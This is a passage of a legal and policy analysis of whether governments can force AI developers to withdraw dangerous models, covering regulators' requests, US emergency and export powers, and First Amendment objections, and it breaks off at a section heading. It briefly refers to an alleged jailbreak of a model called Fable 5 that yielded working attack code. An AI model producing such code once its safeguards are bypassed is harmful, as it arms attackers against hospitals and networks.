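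Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X offered safeguards. X had announced in mid-January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. By then Britain and California had also opened investigations, so it is hard to say how much the two blocks contributed to that change. A national block is enough for a government worried about harm to its own citizens, but it leaves the model running everywhere else, so it would do little about a model that helps foreign hackers.

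### What persuaded companies to comply

In these cases, every company that agreed to a request was dealing with a regulator that could take harsher action next. X is the clearest example, and the Korean commission had a reputation for tough enforcement. But formal powers alone were not enough. Italy's order threatened DeepSeek with criminal penalties, but the company had no office in the EU and no representative there until May 2025. Berlin had little leverage over DeepSeek and ended up asking Apple and Google for help.

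A government's threat is more credible when the company has an office in the country, though companies without one sometimes obey. OpenAI had no office in the EU in March 2023, but it blocked Italian users within a day of the Italian regulator's order. It wanted to stay in Europe, and regulators elsewhere in the EU were watching the Italian case.

Market size doesn't explain much either. Germany has about 30 million more people than South Korea, but DeepSeek cooperated with the Koreans. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference to the Korean regulator's stronger leverage, structures for holding the company to account, and commercial incentives. They also point out that DeepSeek can do without Western customers. Its downloads rose by 960% in the nine months after it released its R1 model in January 2025, and by one estimate it has 89% of the market in China and 43% in Russia.

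Whether companies complied also depended heavily on what the regulator asked for. None of the requests that companies obeyed required cutting off existing users. Meta postponed something it had not started, and DeepSeek's existing Korean users kept their access. OpenAI, in Italy, was the only company in the table that shut off a service to existing users, and it was obeying an order. In June 2026 American officials asked Anthropic for much more than any regulator in the table had obtained by asking, so its refusal fits the pattern.

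These explanations are hard to separate because there are so few cases, and in each one several explanations predict the same outcome. The European and Korean regulators were also enforcing privacy laws that gave them standing powers and years of precedents, whereas American officials in June had to rely on export rules.

### Requests that stay secret

Companies complied with two of the four requests in the table. The overall compliance rate may differ, because the public hears of only some requests. A developer that cuts off a suspicious customer has no reason to announce it, and an official who gives up after a refusal has little reason to mention it. Berlin's request of 6 May became public seven weeks later, and only because DeepSeek had not complied.

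The size of the distortion depends on how often each outcome leaks. Suppose developers obey a share *c* of all requests, and that the public learns of a share *a* of the obeyed ones and a share *b* of the refused ones. The share of known requests that developers obeyed is then *ca* / (*ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*). Very different worlds produce the same even split:

| Requests that developers really obey | Obeyed requests that become public | Refused requests that become public | Obeyed share of the public cases |
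| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 45% | 5% | 50% |

The last row is the least plausible, since a refusal that leads officials to issue an order usually becomes public, as Anthropic's did. But regulators also like to announce their successes, as the Korean and Irish ones did, so the true rate could be above or below half.

Governments could do much to show whether developers comply by publishing how many withdrawal requests they make and how developers respond. They could delay the figures and leave out names where secrecy matters. Google has published counts of official requests to remove content from its services since 2010, including how often it complies. A similar record for AI models would also need to include the scope of each request, because closing one account is a much smaller concession than shutting down a model.

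## Whether existing US emergency powers can compel a withdrawal

American officials say that they, like the regulators whose requests companies obeyed, already have harsher measures available. At the House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", according to S&P Global.

The laws officials might use are the Defense Production Act of 1950, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 and a wartime section of the Communications Act of 1934. Congress wrote none of them to take a dangerous AI model off the market. Each lets officials compel only certain actions, and only after they make a required finding, so a withdrawal would have to meet both conditions.

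### Priority orders and allocation

Congress passed the Defense Production Act early in the Korean War, when the military needed steel, copper and aluminium that civilian manufacturers also wanted. Section 101 of the Act, codified as *Priority in contracts and orders*, gives the president two powers that make up most of Title I.

Under the priority power, the president can make a company accept a government order and fill it before anyone else's. Agencies routinely use this power in military purchasing. If Anthropic were short of servers, such an order could give the Pentagon first access and slow service for other customers. But a priority order doesn't take a model off the market, because the company can keep selling to everyone else once it has filled the government's order. Officials probably couldn't avoid this limit by ordering the "service" of shutting down. Rozenshtein (2026) explains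 in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that a company may normally reject an order for a service it does not perform, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

The allocation power is broader. The president can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defence. During the Korean War the government used it to divide scarce metals between military and civilian producers. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, has documented that presidents have barely used it since.

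Congress narrowed the allocation power in 1953. The president may use Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without serious disruption to civilian supply. Congress also let the Act's power to requisition property expire that year, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. That power would have come closest to letting the government seize a model.

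The president can make this finding quickly. On 18 March 2020, President Trump used one sentence of an executive order to make it for masks, ventilators and all other medical resources needed against Covid-19.

Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime, which the Act punishes with a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. That fine is tiny for a frontier developer such as OpenAI, which was taking in $10,000 about every 16 seconds at the end of 2025. The general federal law on fines can raise the $10,000 limit, and the government can also ask a court for an injunction.

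### What the Pentagon's threat tested

The nearest thing to a test of these powers on an AI developer is the threat that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, made to Anthropic on 24 February 2026. In 2023, President Biden used only the Act's information-gathering provisions, to make AI developers report on training and safety tests.

Hegseth wanted Anthropic to supply a model rather than withdraw one, and Rozenshtein's analysis depends on what Hegseth would have demanded. If he had ordered Anthropic to supply Claude without its contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, he could have argued that the government was buying the same model on different conditions. Rozenshtein thought the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favoured the government in that case. If Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude, the company could have replied that he was demanding a product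 it did not make, and the Act does not clearly allow that.

By the administration's account, officials asked Anthropic in June to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the same distinction applies to these two requests. An order to produce a new classifier, as Anthropic eventually did, would resemble forced retraining. An order to stop offering the models would avoid the objection to forced retraining because it would not require Anthropic to build anything, but the government would still have to show that it was allocating something.

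Hegseth never issued the order. Rozenshtein expected that a company which received one would obey under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and ask a court to suspend it within days. He also quotes Baker's remark that in some cases "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage," but it was not sufficient in February, when Anthropic refused.

### How allocation might reach a withdrawal

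A government lawyer told to withdraw a model under the Act would probably start with the Commerce Department's rules. *Allocation Actions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, describes a directive as an order that requires a company to take or refrain from an action. Its examples include stopping production of an item and prohibiting the use of selected services.

The lawyer could then argue that defending hospitals and power grids against hackers counts as national defence, because the Act's definition includes protecting critical infrastructure. The lawyer could add that models as capable as Mythos 5 are scarce, because very few companies make them and the supply of servers limits how many people can use them. On this argument, the government could direct Anthropic to reserve the model for organisations that defend important networks and to stop offering it to the public.

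A partial precedent dates from April 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to stop companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval. Companies had to turn away willing buyers abroad so that Americans would get the supplies first.

The government might not need the special finding about the civilian market. Congress added "services" to the allocation power in 1991, but the restriction that requires the finding still refers only to a "material", and a hosted model looks more like a service. Anthropic could answer that the Act's definition of materials includes some related services and technical information. It could also question whether Congress meant to protect buyers of copper but not buyers of software.

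The Commerce Department's partial exemption for Mythos 5 on 26 June is roughly what an allocation for network defenders under the Defense Production Act would look like. The department granted it by amending its export letter, so nobody tested whether the Act would have supported the same result.

The main difficulty is that allocation is meant for shortages. Commerce's rules allow it only when priority orders cannot secure enough supply for national defence, or when relying on them would severely disrupt the normal economy. In June the government had enough access to Fable 5 and wanted fewer people to have it. If officials thought a model too dangerous for anyone to use, there would be no defence user to allocate it to, and the argument for allocation would fail altogether.

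The rules also prohibit rationing at the retail level, and Fable 5 was on sale to the general public. They also prohibit making any supplier give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. An order to withdraw Fable 5 but not rival models would be hard to reconcile with the second rule, although the department might point out that Anthropic could keep selling its other models.

Procedure would also slow a withdrawal. Commerce must first prepare a plan that sets out the supply problem, the effect on civilians and the order's duration, and every order must have an end date. The department could rewrite its rules, but the Act requires it to consult the public first. A court would more likely than not reject a withdrawal ordered on this basis. The government would have a respectable case only for a partial withdrawal that moved a scarce model from the public to defenders.

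### Congress extends the Act to 11 December

In December 2025, Congress set most of the Defense Production Act's powers to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Congress then extended them to 11 December through a stopgap spending bill. The extension clause, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), changes only the expiry date.

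GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the stopgap became law in early September, after votes of 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House. Trump invoked the Act on 22 October to expand petroleum capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). On the same day, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described funding for a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. Both were attempts to increase production, which is how presidents normally use the Act.

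Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act at least 53 times but has also let it lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies cannot issue new contracts with priority ratings during a lapse. If Congress misses the December deadline, the allocation argument will have no practical effect until Congress renews the Act.

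A longer renewal might also limit when the president could use Title I. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would extend the Act to September 2031 but let the president use Title I only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April, and by mid-August nobody had introduced a Senate version. Under the bill, a president who wanted a model withdrawn would have to rely on a national emergency. That would be a small obstacle, because President Obama declared one over foreign hacking in 2015 and his successors have kept renewing it.

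### The legal grounds of the June letter

The government chose export controls in June, and the law behind them, the Export Control Reform Act, has several practical advantages. The Act has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. Its criminal penalties reach $1 million and 20 years in prison for each violation. It also exempts the department's decisions from the ordinary law on challenging agency action, so a company challenging one generally has to show that officials plainly exceeded their powers or breached the Constitution.

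The Commerce Department usually controls an item by describing it on a public list that applies to every exporter. It has also used confidential "is informed" letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

*U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that the licence requirement in Lutnick's letter was to last until the department sent another letter. An allocation order, by contrast, needs an end date.

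Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a US law firm, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Lutnick cited section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for using the rule. But the rule concerns named countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for applying it to every foreign person. The government could reply that a narrower control would have been easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer can easily sign up through a company in Germany. That would justify some breadth, but it is a weak reason for cutting off Britain's AI Security Institute.

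Lutnick also cited a section of the 2018 Act on emerging technologies essential to national security. The U.S. Code allows the department to set interim controls on such technologies by informing a person that a license is required, which appears to describe the June letter. However, the power applies only to technology the government has already identified through a separate process, which must involve several agencies and include a public comment period.

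On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process before treating the models as emerging technology. In the same letter, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether other public models have the same abilities and what would persuade the department to lift the controls. Kessler later said that such letters need no interagency review. That may be an adequate answer for the military intelligence rule, but it doesn't explain how the department could use the emerging technology section without first identifying the technology.

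### Whether answering a prompt "releases" technology

Even if both grounds were sound, the letter could only restrict exports. The deemed-export rule covers foreign nationals inside the United States only when someone releases controlled technology or source code to them. It is unclear whether Anthropic releases either when Claude answers such a user's question.

In his June article, Rozenshtein distinguishes between the model's weights, its answers and access to the running model. The weights are the easiest case. Copying them to a server abroad is an export, and giving a foreign employee in California access to them probably counts as a release. But ordinary users never receive the weights.

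It is doubtful whether giving users access to a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the export control bureau explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to a technology isn't one either. A user who sends a prompt does not see the model's weights, its source code or a description of its design. The bureau also published advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that do not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Mayer Brown notes that the industry has relied on them widely and that they were still on the bureau's website in June.

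The House seems to have agreed that existing law falls short. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control remote access to restricted technology. Judges often give little weight to bills that have not become law, because members may vote for a bill simply to remove doubt. Still, the government's case is somewhat weaker because the House thought the change worth making five months before the letter.

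The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this to Claude. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access gradually transfers technology. But the export rules have already dealt with a similar problem. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly cannot read. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code.

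The government could instead argue that some individual answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology broadly, as information necessary to develop, produce or use certain controlled items, and working attack code might qualify. This is probably the strongest argument about Fable 5, because the alleged jailbreak concerned that kind of answer. But it would justify blocking dangerous answers more readily than harmless ones, such as recipes. The letter also named the models without mentioning their answers or any item the answers might help to build.

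Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. He also said that export laws are "not a roving license to ban unsafe products". Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

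The courts may not settle the question soon. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive cancelled, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the government could argue that there was nothing left to decide.

Next time, the department could publish technical thresholds in a holding category of its control list, as Mayer Brown suggests, so that all developers would know which models it considers dangerous. That would answer the complaint that it singled out one company, but it would not make sending a prompt to a model an export.

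### Users whom an export order cannot reach

Export controls do not stop a developer from serving American citizens in the United States if it can tell who its users are, but that is difficult. The regulations treat permanent residents like citizens, so Anthropic would have needed to know each user's immigration status as well as nationality. Greenberg Traurig's legal guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warns that business customers may also give foreign staff access indirectly, through an internal tool or a sales platform that sends requests to a controlled model.

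But a developer that has been through this once, or watched it happen, has good reason to prepare. It could verify business customers in advance, make them responsible for their own staff, and keep a version of the model for users who have proved their status. The next letter would then work as written, cutting off foreign users while most verified Americans, including any criminals, kept access. An export order therefore becomes less like a withdrawal as developers get better at complying.

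### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is the basis of most American sanctions. Once the president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, he can block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. For hosted models, the act has one clear advantage over export controls. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so officials would need to show only that Anthropic had sold the service, not that it had released technology.

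The obstacle is an exemption known as the Berman Amendment. The president may not use the Act to restrict imports or exports of "informational materials", such as books, films and news, whatever the medium. In 2020 Trump used the Act to try to remove TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, but two federal judges blocked the restrictions, largely because they found that the exemption probably protected what users shared there. Congress wrote a separate statute for TikTok in 2024.

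A chatbot's answers are text, and Legion LegalTech argued in its lawsuit that the exemption covers Fable 5 and its output. The government would have two decent replies. The Treasury reads the exemption as covering only material that already exists when the parties make their deal, and Claude writes its answers on demand. The exemption also leaves out some exports that other laws control on security grounds, which might include attack code. Both replies are better suited to blocking hacking tools than a general-purpose assistant.

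In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act's power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. The decision does not directly prevent a ban on transactions, which is much closer to the Act's wording. It matters mainly for its reasoning, which Rozenshtein describes as an application of the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, judges want clear language from Congress before they accept that an old statute gives the executive a vast new power. A president who used a sanctions law or the Defense Production Act to switch off a product with hundreds of millions of users could face the same scepticism, though Rozenshtein notes that Congress plainly meant the Defense Production Act to authorise some compulsion.

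Officials have more power over foreign developers. A 2019 order under the Act, Executive Order 13873, lets the Commerce Department restrict technology from foreign adversaries. In 2024 the department used it to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States and, after a transition period, from updating it. The ban was in practice a forced withdrawal, and the department could attempt the same with a Chinese chatbot, subject to the exemption. Harvard Law Review's essay finds the order a poor fit for the controls on Anthropic, because Trump designed it to keep foreign products out.

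### The wartime communications power

Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a war or the threat of one, and radio stations in a wider range of emergencies. The government would have to compensate the owners. It might argue that a data centre's internet connection is a wire communication facility, but no president has used the section to shut down an internet service. Closing the connection would also cut off every other business in the building. An alleged jailbreak would not come close to justifying the use of this wartime power.

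### What the gaps mean for the claim that no new law is needed

| Law | What it lets the government compel | Finding it needs | Can it make a company stop offering a model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Production Act, priority orders | Accepting government orders and filling them first | The order is necessary or appropriate for national defence | No |
| Defense Production Act, allocation | Reserving or diverting goods, services and capacity | The same, plus a supply problem and, for general civilian distribution of a material, a finding by the president that it is scarce and essential | Perhaps, if a scarce model goes to defenders instead of the public; untested |
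| Export Control Reform Act, "is informed" letter | Getting a licence before exporting to foreign persons | An unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence, or an identified emerging technology | For foreign users, if remote use counts as an export; for Americans, only as a side effect |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Ending dealings in which foreigners have an interest | A declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | Possibly for foreign users, subject to the exemption; more readily for a foreign adversary's product |
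| Communications Act, section 706 | Closing communications facilities | For wire facilities, a proclaimed war or threat of war | Only by cutting the connection; untested |

None of these laws clearly lets an official order an American developer to stop serving Americans because its model is dangerous. Supporters of the present arrangement can reasonably answer that the June letter worked, whatever its legal flaws. The criminal penalties are severe and court review is narrow, so a cautious company will obey a legally doubtful letter first and contest it afterwards. If the danger comes from foreign users of a hosted model, officials can probably get the company to comply for a few weeks.

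That effect would be hard to rely on. A developer with a working identity check could comply and keep its American business. One with enough money and good lawyers might go straight to court, and a single ruling that prompts are not exports would remove most of the threat for every developer.

Some dangers also have little to do with foreigners. If a criminal group in Texas were using a jailbroken model against hospitals, an export letter would not target the group. In the Hugging Face case, a letter might have kept OpenAI's foreign employees from accessing the weights of its unreleased model, but the company's American employees could have kept running it.

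If the Senate passed the Remote Access Security Act and the president signed it, the Commerce Department would have much firmer authority to cut off foreign users of a controlled model. It would still need another law, or the developer's agreement, to withdraw the model from Americans.

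## First Amendment objections to forced withdrawal

Even if Congress clearly authorized officials to withdraw a model from Americans, a developer or its customers could challenge a withdrawal under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech from government restriction. No American court appears to have ruled on such a challenge.

A judge would first ask whether withdrawing a model restricts anything that counts as speech. If it doesn't, the government needs only a rational reason and almost always wins. If it does, the test depends on why the law restricts speech. A law that restricts speech for reasons unrelated to its content faces intermediate scrutiny, so it must advance an important public interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. A law that restricts speech because of its content faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government must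 prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it.

Challengers could argue that a withdrawal restricts the model's code, the developer's expression through the model's answers, or the users' right to read those answers.

### Code and weights

The idea that software can be speech comes from lawsuits over encryption in the 1990s, when American export rules required a licence to publish strong encryption programs online. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish the source code of one he had written. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel held that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained speech, because cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas. The full court agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's opinion, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

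Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code on his website for a course. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court added that judges must consider what the code does when a computer runs it, and sent the case back to the lower court.

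These rulings are most useful to developers of open-weight models. Researchers download weights, study and alter them, and publish the results. An order to remove the files would interrupt that exchange. The export rules already reflect some of this concern. As Harvard Law Review points out, they exempt widely distributed software, much as sanctions law exempts informational materials.

The government's best reply is that nobody reads weights the way a programmer reads source code. Even experts can learn little from a model's billions of weights until a computer runs the model. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about a program that unlocked DVDs, an appeals court accepted that code was speech but upheld an order against publishing the program, because the order targeted what the program did.

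The argument that code is speech is weak for a hosted model. Anthropic does not publish Fable 5's weights, so a withdrawal stops it from selling a service rather than from publishing code. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, claims more broadly that "AI tools are speech" because they represent their developers' views and choices. For a hosted model, that claim depends on the model's answers.

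### The developer's voice in a model's answers

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media companies remove or rank posts. The majority wrote that a company can be expressing itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, extends this reasoning to AI and considers a developer's choices about training data, model objectives and guardrails as expressive as a newspaper editor's choices. Anthropic could make this argument fairly well, because it publishes a long document describing the values it trains Claude to hold.

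But an editor can read an article before printing it, whereas nobody at Anthropic reads Claude's answers before users do. Developers also warn customers that the answers may be wrong, which makes it harder for them to claim the answers as their own statements. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company that leaves moderation to an AI tool has made an expressive choice of its own. Barthold thinks requiring a human choice behind each output is legally mistaken and unworkable.

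In August 2026 a federal judge in San Jose took a narrower view of what counts as a company's expression, rejecting technology companies' motions in a dispute over California's law on algorithmic feeds. According to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticises the ruling, the court found that the First Amendment protects blocking speech but not recommending it. A government lawyer could argue that a chatbot producing whatever its user asks for resembles a feed that predicts what the user will like. Anthropic could answer that Claude also refuses requests, and that refusing resembles blocking.

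The best-known ruling on chatbot answers is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. After her son's suicide, a Florida mother sued the maker of an app that lets users talk to AI characters. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss most of the case despite the company's First Amendment defense. Courthouse News quotes her as writing that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" and that the company had failed to explain why words "strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech.

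The ruling has limited weight. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* notes that Conway's heading limited the conclusion to "at this stage". She also declined to send the question to an appeals court, and the case later settled. Other judges need not follow her, and *Garcia* was a claim for damages over one death, while a withdrawal would stop a model from answering anyone. OpenAI is raising a First Amendment defence in a Florida case, where a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

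### The user's right to receive answers

Challengers may do better by starting with the reader's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the addressee's rights, so it did not matter whether the foreign publisher had any. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, applies this reasoning to chatbots, arguing that users may have a right to receive information even when its source has no right to speak.

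Barthold uses *Smith v. California* (1959) to answer the objection that users are entitled only to what remains after the government regulates the supplier. The Court struck down a rule that held booksellers responsible for obscene books on their shelves even if they did not know what the books contained. Cautious booksellers would have stocked fewer books, leaving the public with less to read. Barthold argues that shutting down a model similarly restricts its users, even if the order is addressed only to the developer.

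Even *Garcia* gives developers some support for asserting their users' right to receive speech. Judge Conway let the company do so, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). This lets developers defend their customers' interests without first proving that a model's answers are their own expression.

The government would reply that a right to receive speech requires a speaker. In a 1976 case about advertising prescription drug prices, the Supreme Court said that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker". The America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* raises the question of who is speaking when a chatbot answers. The government could add that nobody has a right to a particular product. Americans who lost access to Fable 5 in June could still use Opus 4.8 or a rival model.

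A restriction can violate the First Amendment even when alternatives exist. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred registered sex offenders from social media, although they could still use other websites. OpenAI cited that case in April 2026, when a court ordered it to cut off one person's access to ChatGPT. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the court did not discuss the user's First Amendment rights.

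The Supreme Court has held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so an export order targeted narrowly at them would be relatively safe from a First Amendment challenge. The June letter was harder to defend because it also covered foreign nationals living in the United States and, in practice, cut off American users.

### Prior restraint and the *Freedman* safeguards

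A prior restraint stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards, and American courts are especially hostile to it. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's warnings about national security. A developer could describe a forced withdrawal as a prior restraint on every answer the model would have given, including harmless ones.

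The government could answer with *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), which arose when New York tried to close an adult bookshop because customers used the premises for prostitution. The Supreme Court found no First Amendment problem, because the closure had nothing to do with the books and the owner could sell them elsewhere. If officials shut down a model because it is damaging a power grid, they can likewise argue that the shutdown has nothing to do with the model's conversations.

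If a withdrawal does amount to censorship by licence, it also needs procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. The Supreme Court struck down the system and required three protections:

- The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film.
- Within a short, fixed time, the censor must either allow the film or go to court to stop it. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and only preserve the status quo.
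- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

The AI Kill Switch Act would not meet these requirements. The secretary of homeland security can leave an order in force without asking a judge to approve it. The company must ask the appeals court for review, and the Act sets no deadline for the court's decision. Suspending a released model also raises a problem that did not arise in *Freedman*. Holding back a film that nobody has seen preserves the status quo while approval is pending, but even a short suspension of a model that people are using would change it.

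Anthropic's October proposal to California fits *Freedman* much better than the June letter does, because the attorney general would have to ask a court to pause a model. The June letter offered none of the protections *Freedman* requires. In that respect it resembled the encryption licensing rules, which the *Bernstein* panel faulted for lacking firm time limits and proper access to the courts.

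A withdrawal law may not need the *Freedman* safeguards. In a 2002 case about permits for gatherings in Chicago's parks, the Supreme Court held that they do not apply to content-neutral permit rules, which need only adequate standards and court review. Drafters therefore need to know whether a court would regard a withdrawal law as content-based.

### What TikTok's defeat means for AI models

*TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) is the closest Supreme Court case on shutting down a popular service for national security. In 2024 Congress ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose the app stores and other services that kept the app running in the United States. The Court upheld the law without dissent two days before it took effect.

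The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech. It acknowledged that the law, in practice a ban, would burden more than 170 million American users. It applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress's aim of keeping Americans' personal data from China was unrelated to what people said on the app. The justices accepted a reasonable prediction that China might take the data, without proof that it had, and did not require the government to choose the option that restricted speech least.

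That reasoning helps any government that wants a model withdrawn before it has done harm. So does the lower-court ruling, in which the D.C. Circuit (2024) upheld the law while assuming that strict scrutiny applied. That court would also hear challenges to orders under the AI Kill Switch Act.

But TikTok lost partly for reasons that would not apply to Anthropic. A company subject to Chinese law controlled it, and the justices stressed the "inherent narrowness" of their holding and said a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own inquiry. The government had negotiated with ByteDance for years, and Congress had given the company 270 days to sell. By contrast, the Commerce Department issued its letter in June within a day of Amazon's warning.

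Secret evidence would be another problem. The government gave the Court classified material in *TikTok*, but the justices decided the case without it. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that evidence hidden from the other side raises obvious constitutional concerns. If an order to withdraw a model relied on classified tests by the National Security Agency, officials might have to reveal some of them or defend the order without them.

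The Court also reasoned that the TikTok law was content-neutral partly because the company could not escape it by changing what appeared on the app. Anthropic could offer Fable 5 again after training a classifier to block certain answers. A developer could argue that an order that ends when the model stops giving certain answers is aimed at those answers. If lawmakers let a company fix its model instead of losing it, customers are better off, but the order looks more like a restriction on content.

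### Two statutes compared

Suppose Congress is considering two bills. The damage bill would let an agency order the shutdown of a model that has caused physical damage, for example by taking over a water company's pumps. The content bill would let the agency remove a model that gives "dangerous or misleading" answers about public institutions.

| | Damage bill | Content bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
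| What officials must show | The model caused the damage | The model gave forbidden answers |
| Likely test | Intermediate scrutiny at most | Strict scrutiny |
| *Freedman* safeguards | Probably unnecessary | Probably necessary |
| Milder remedies | The law need not choose the mildest, but must not be far too broad | The government must show that a narrower measure would not work |
| Best argument for the challenger | The damage came from persuading a person | Officials are choosing which ideas people may read |

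Under the damage bill, the agency would investigate the pumps and would not need to judge anything the model had said. A court might treat the shutdown like the closure in *Arcara* and apply no First Amendment test, or it might follow *TikTok* and apply intermediate scrutiny, which the government would probably pass if the danger was continuing. An order that kept a repaired model offline for a year would be harder to justify.

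The damage bill would be vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge if it covered harm a model caused by persuading someone. If a chatbot encouraged a user to burn down a warehouse, the damage would result from its message, and a court would look much more closely at the order. Drafters could avoid this by covering only damage that a model does through computers or machines. They should also be careful about adding any duty to publish information. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warns that state laws forcing AI companies to make disclosures may violate the First Amendment.

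The content bill applies to speech because of its subject and lets officials decide which answers about public institutions are misleading. Withdrawing the model would remove its recipes and homework help along with the answers officials disliked. The same statements would still be available in books, on websites and from other models, so a court would doubt that removing one model achieves much. The bill's vague wording would also lead cautious developers to train their models not to criticise public institutions at all.

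A narrower content-based law would be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. Preventing a model from giving workable instructions for a nerve agent is surely a compelling interest, and a court might well uphold an order to block those answers. Removing the whole model would need more justification. A jailbreak could provide it, because it would be evidence that the developer's attempt to block only the dangerous answers had failed.

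The June case falls between the two bills. Officials objected to the attack code that Fable 5 could write, which is text but also does something when a computer runs it. The government could rely on *Corley* to argue that it was regulating what the code does. But under the *TikTok* opinion, laws that define speech by its function or purpose are also content-based. Anthropic would have had a serious argument for strict scrutiny, though judges tend to defer to the government when it predicts threats to national security.

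Even narrow restrictions on AI output can be blocked in court. Minnesota's ban on tools that make realistic fake nude images of identifiable people took effect on 1 August 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued, arguing that the law restricts speech by its content and covers too much (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). A trial judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. On 2 October a federal appeals court put the ban on hold while the case continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The hold is provisional, but the Minnesota law targets only one kind of image, while the content bill would remove a whole model.

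### When a request becomes censorship

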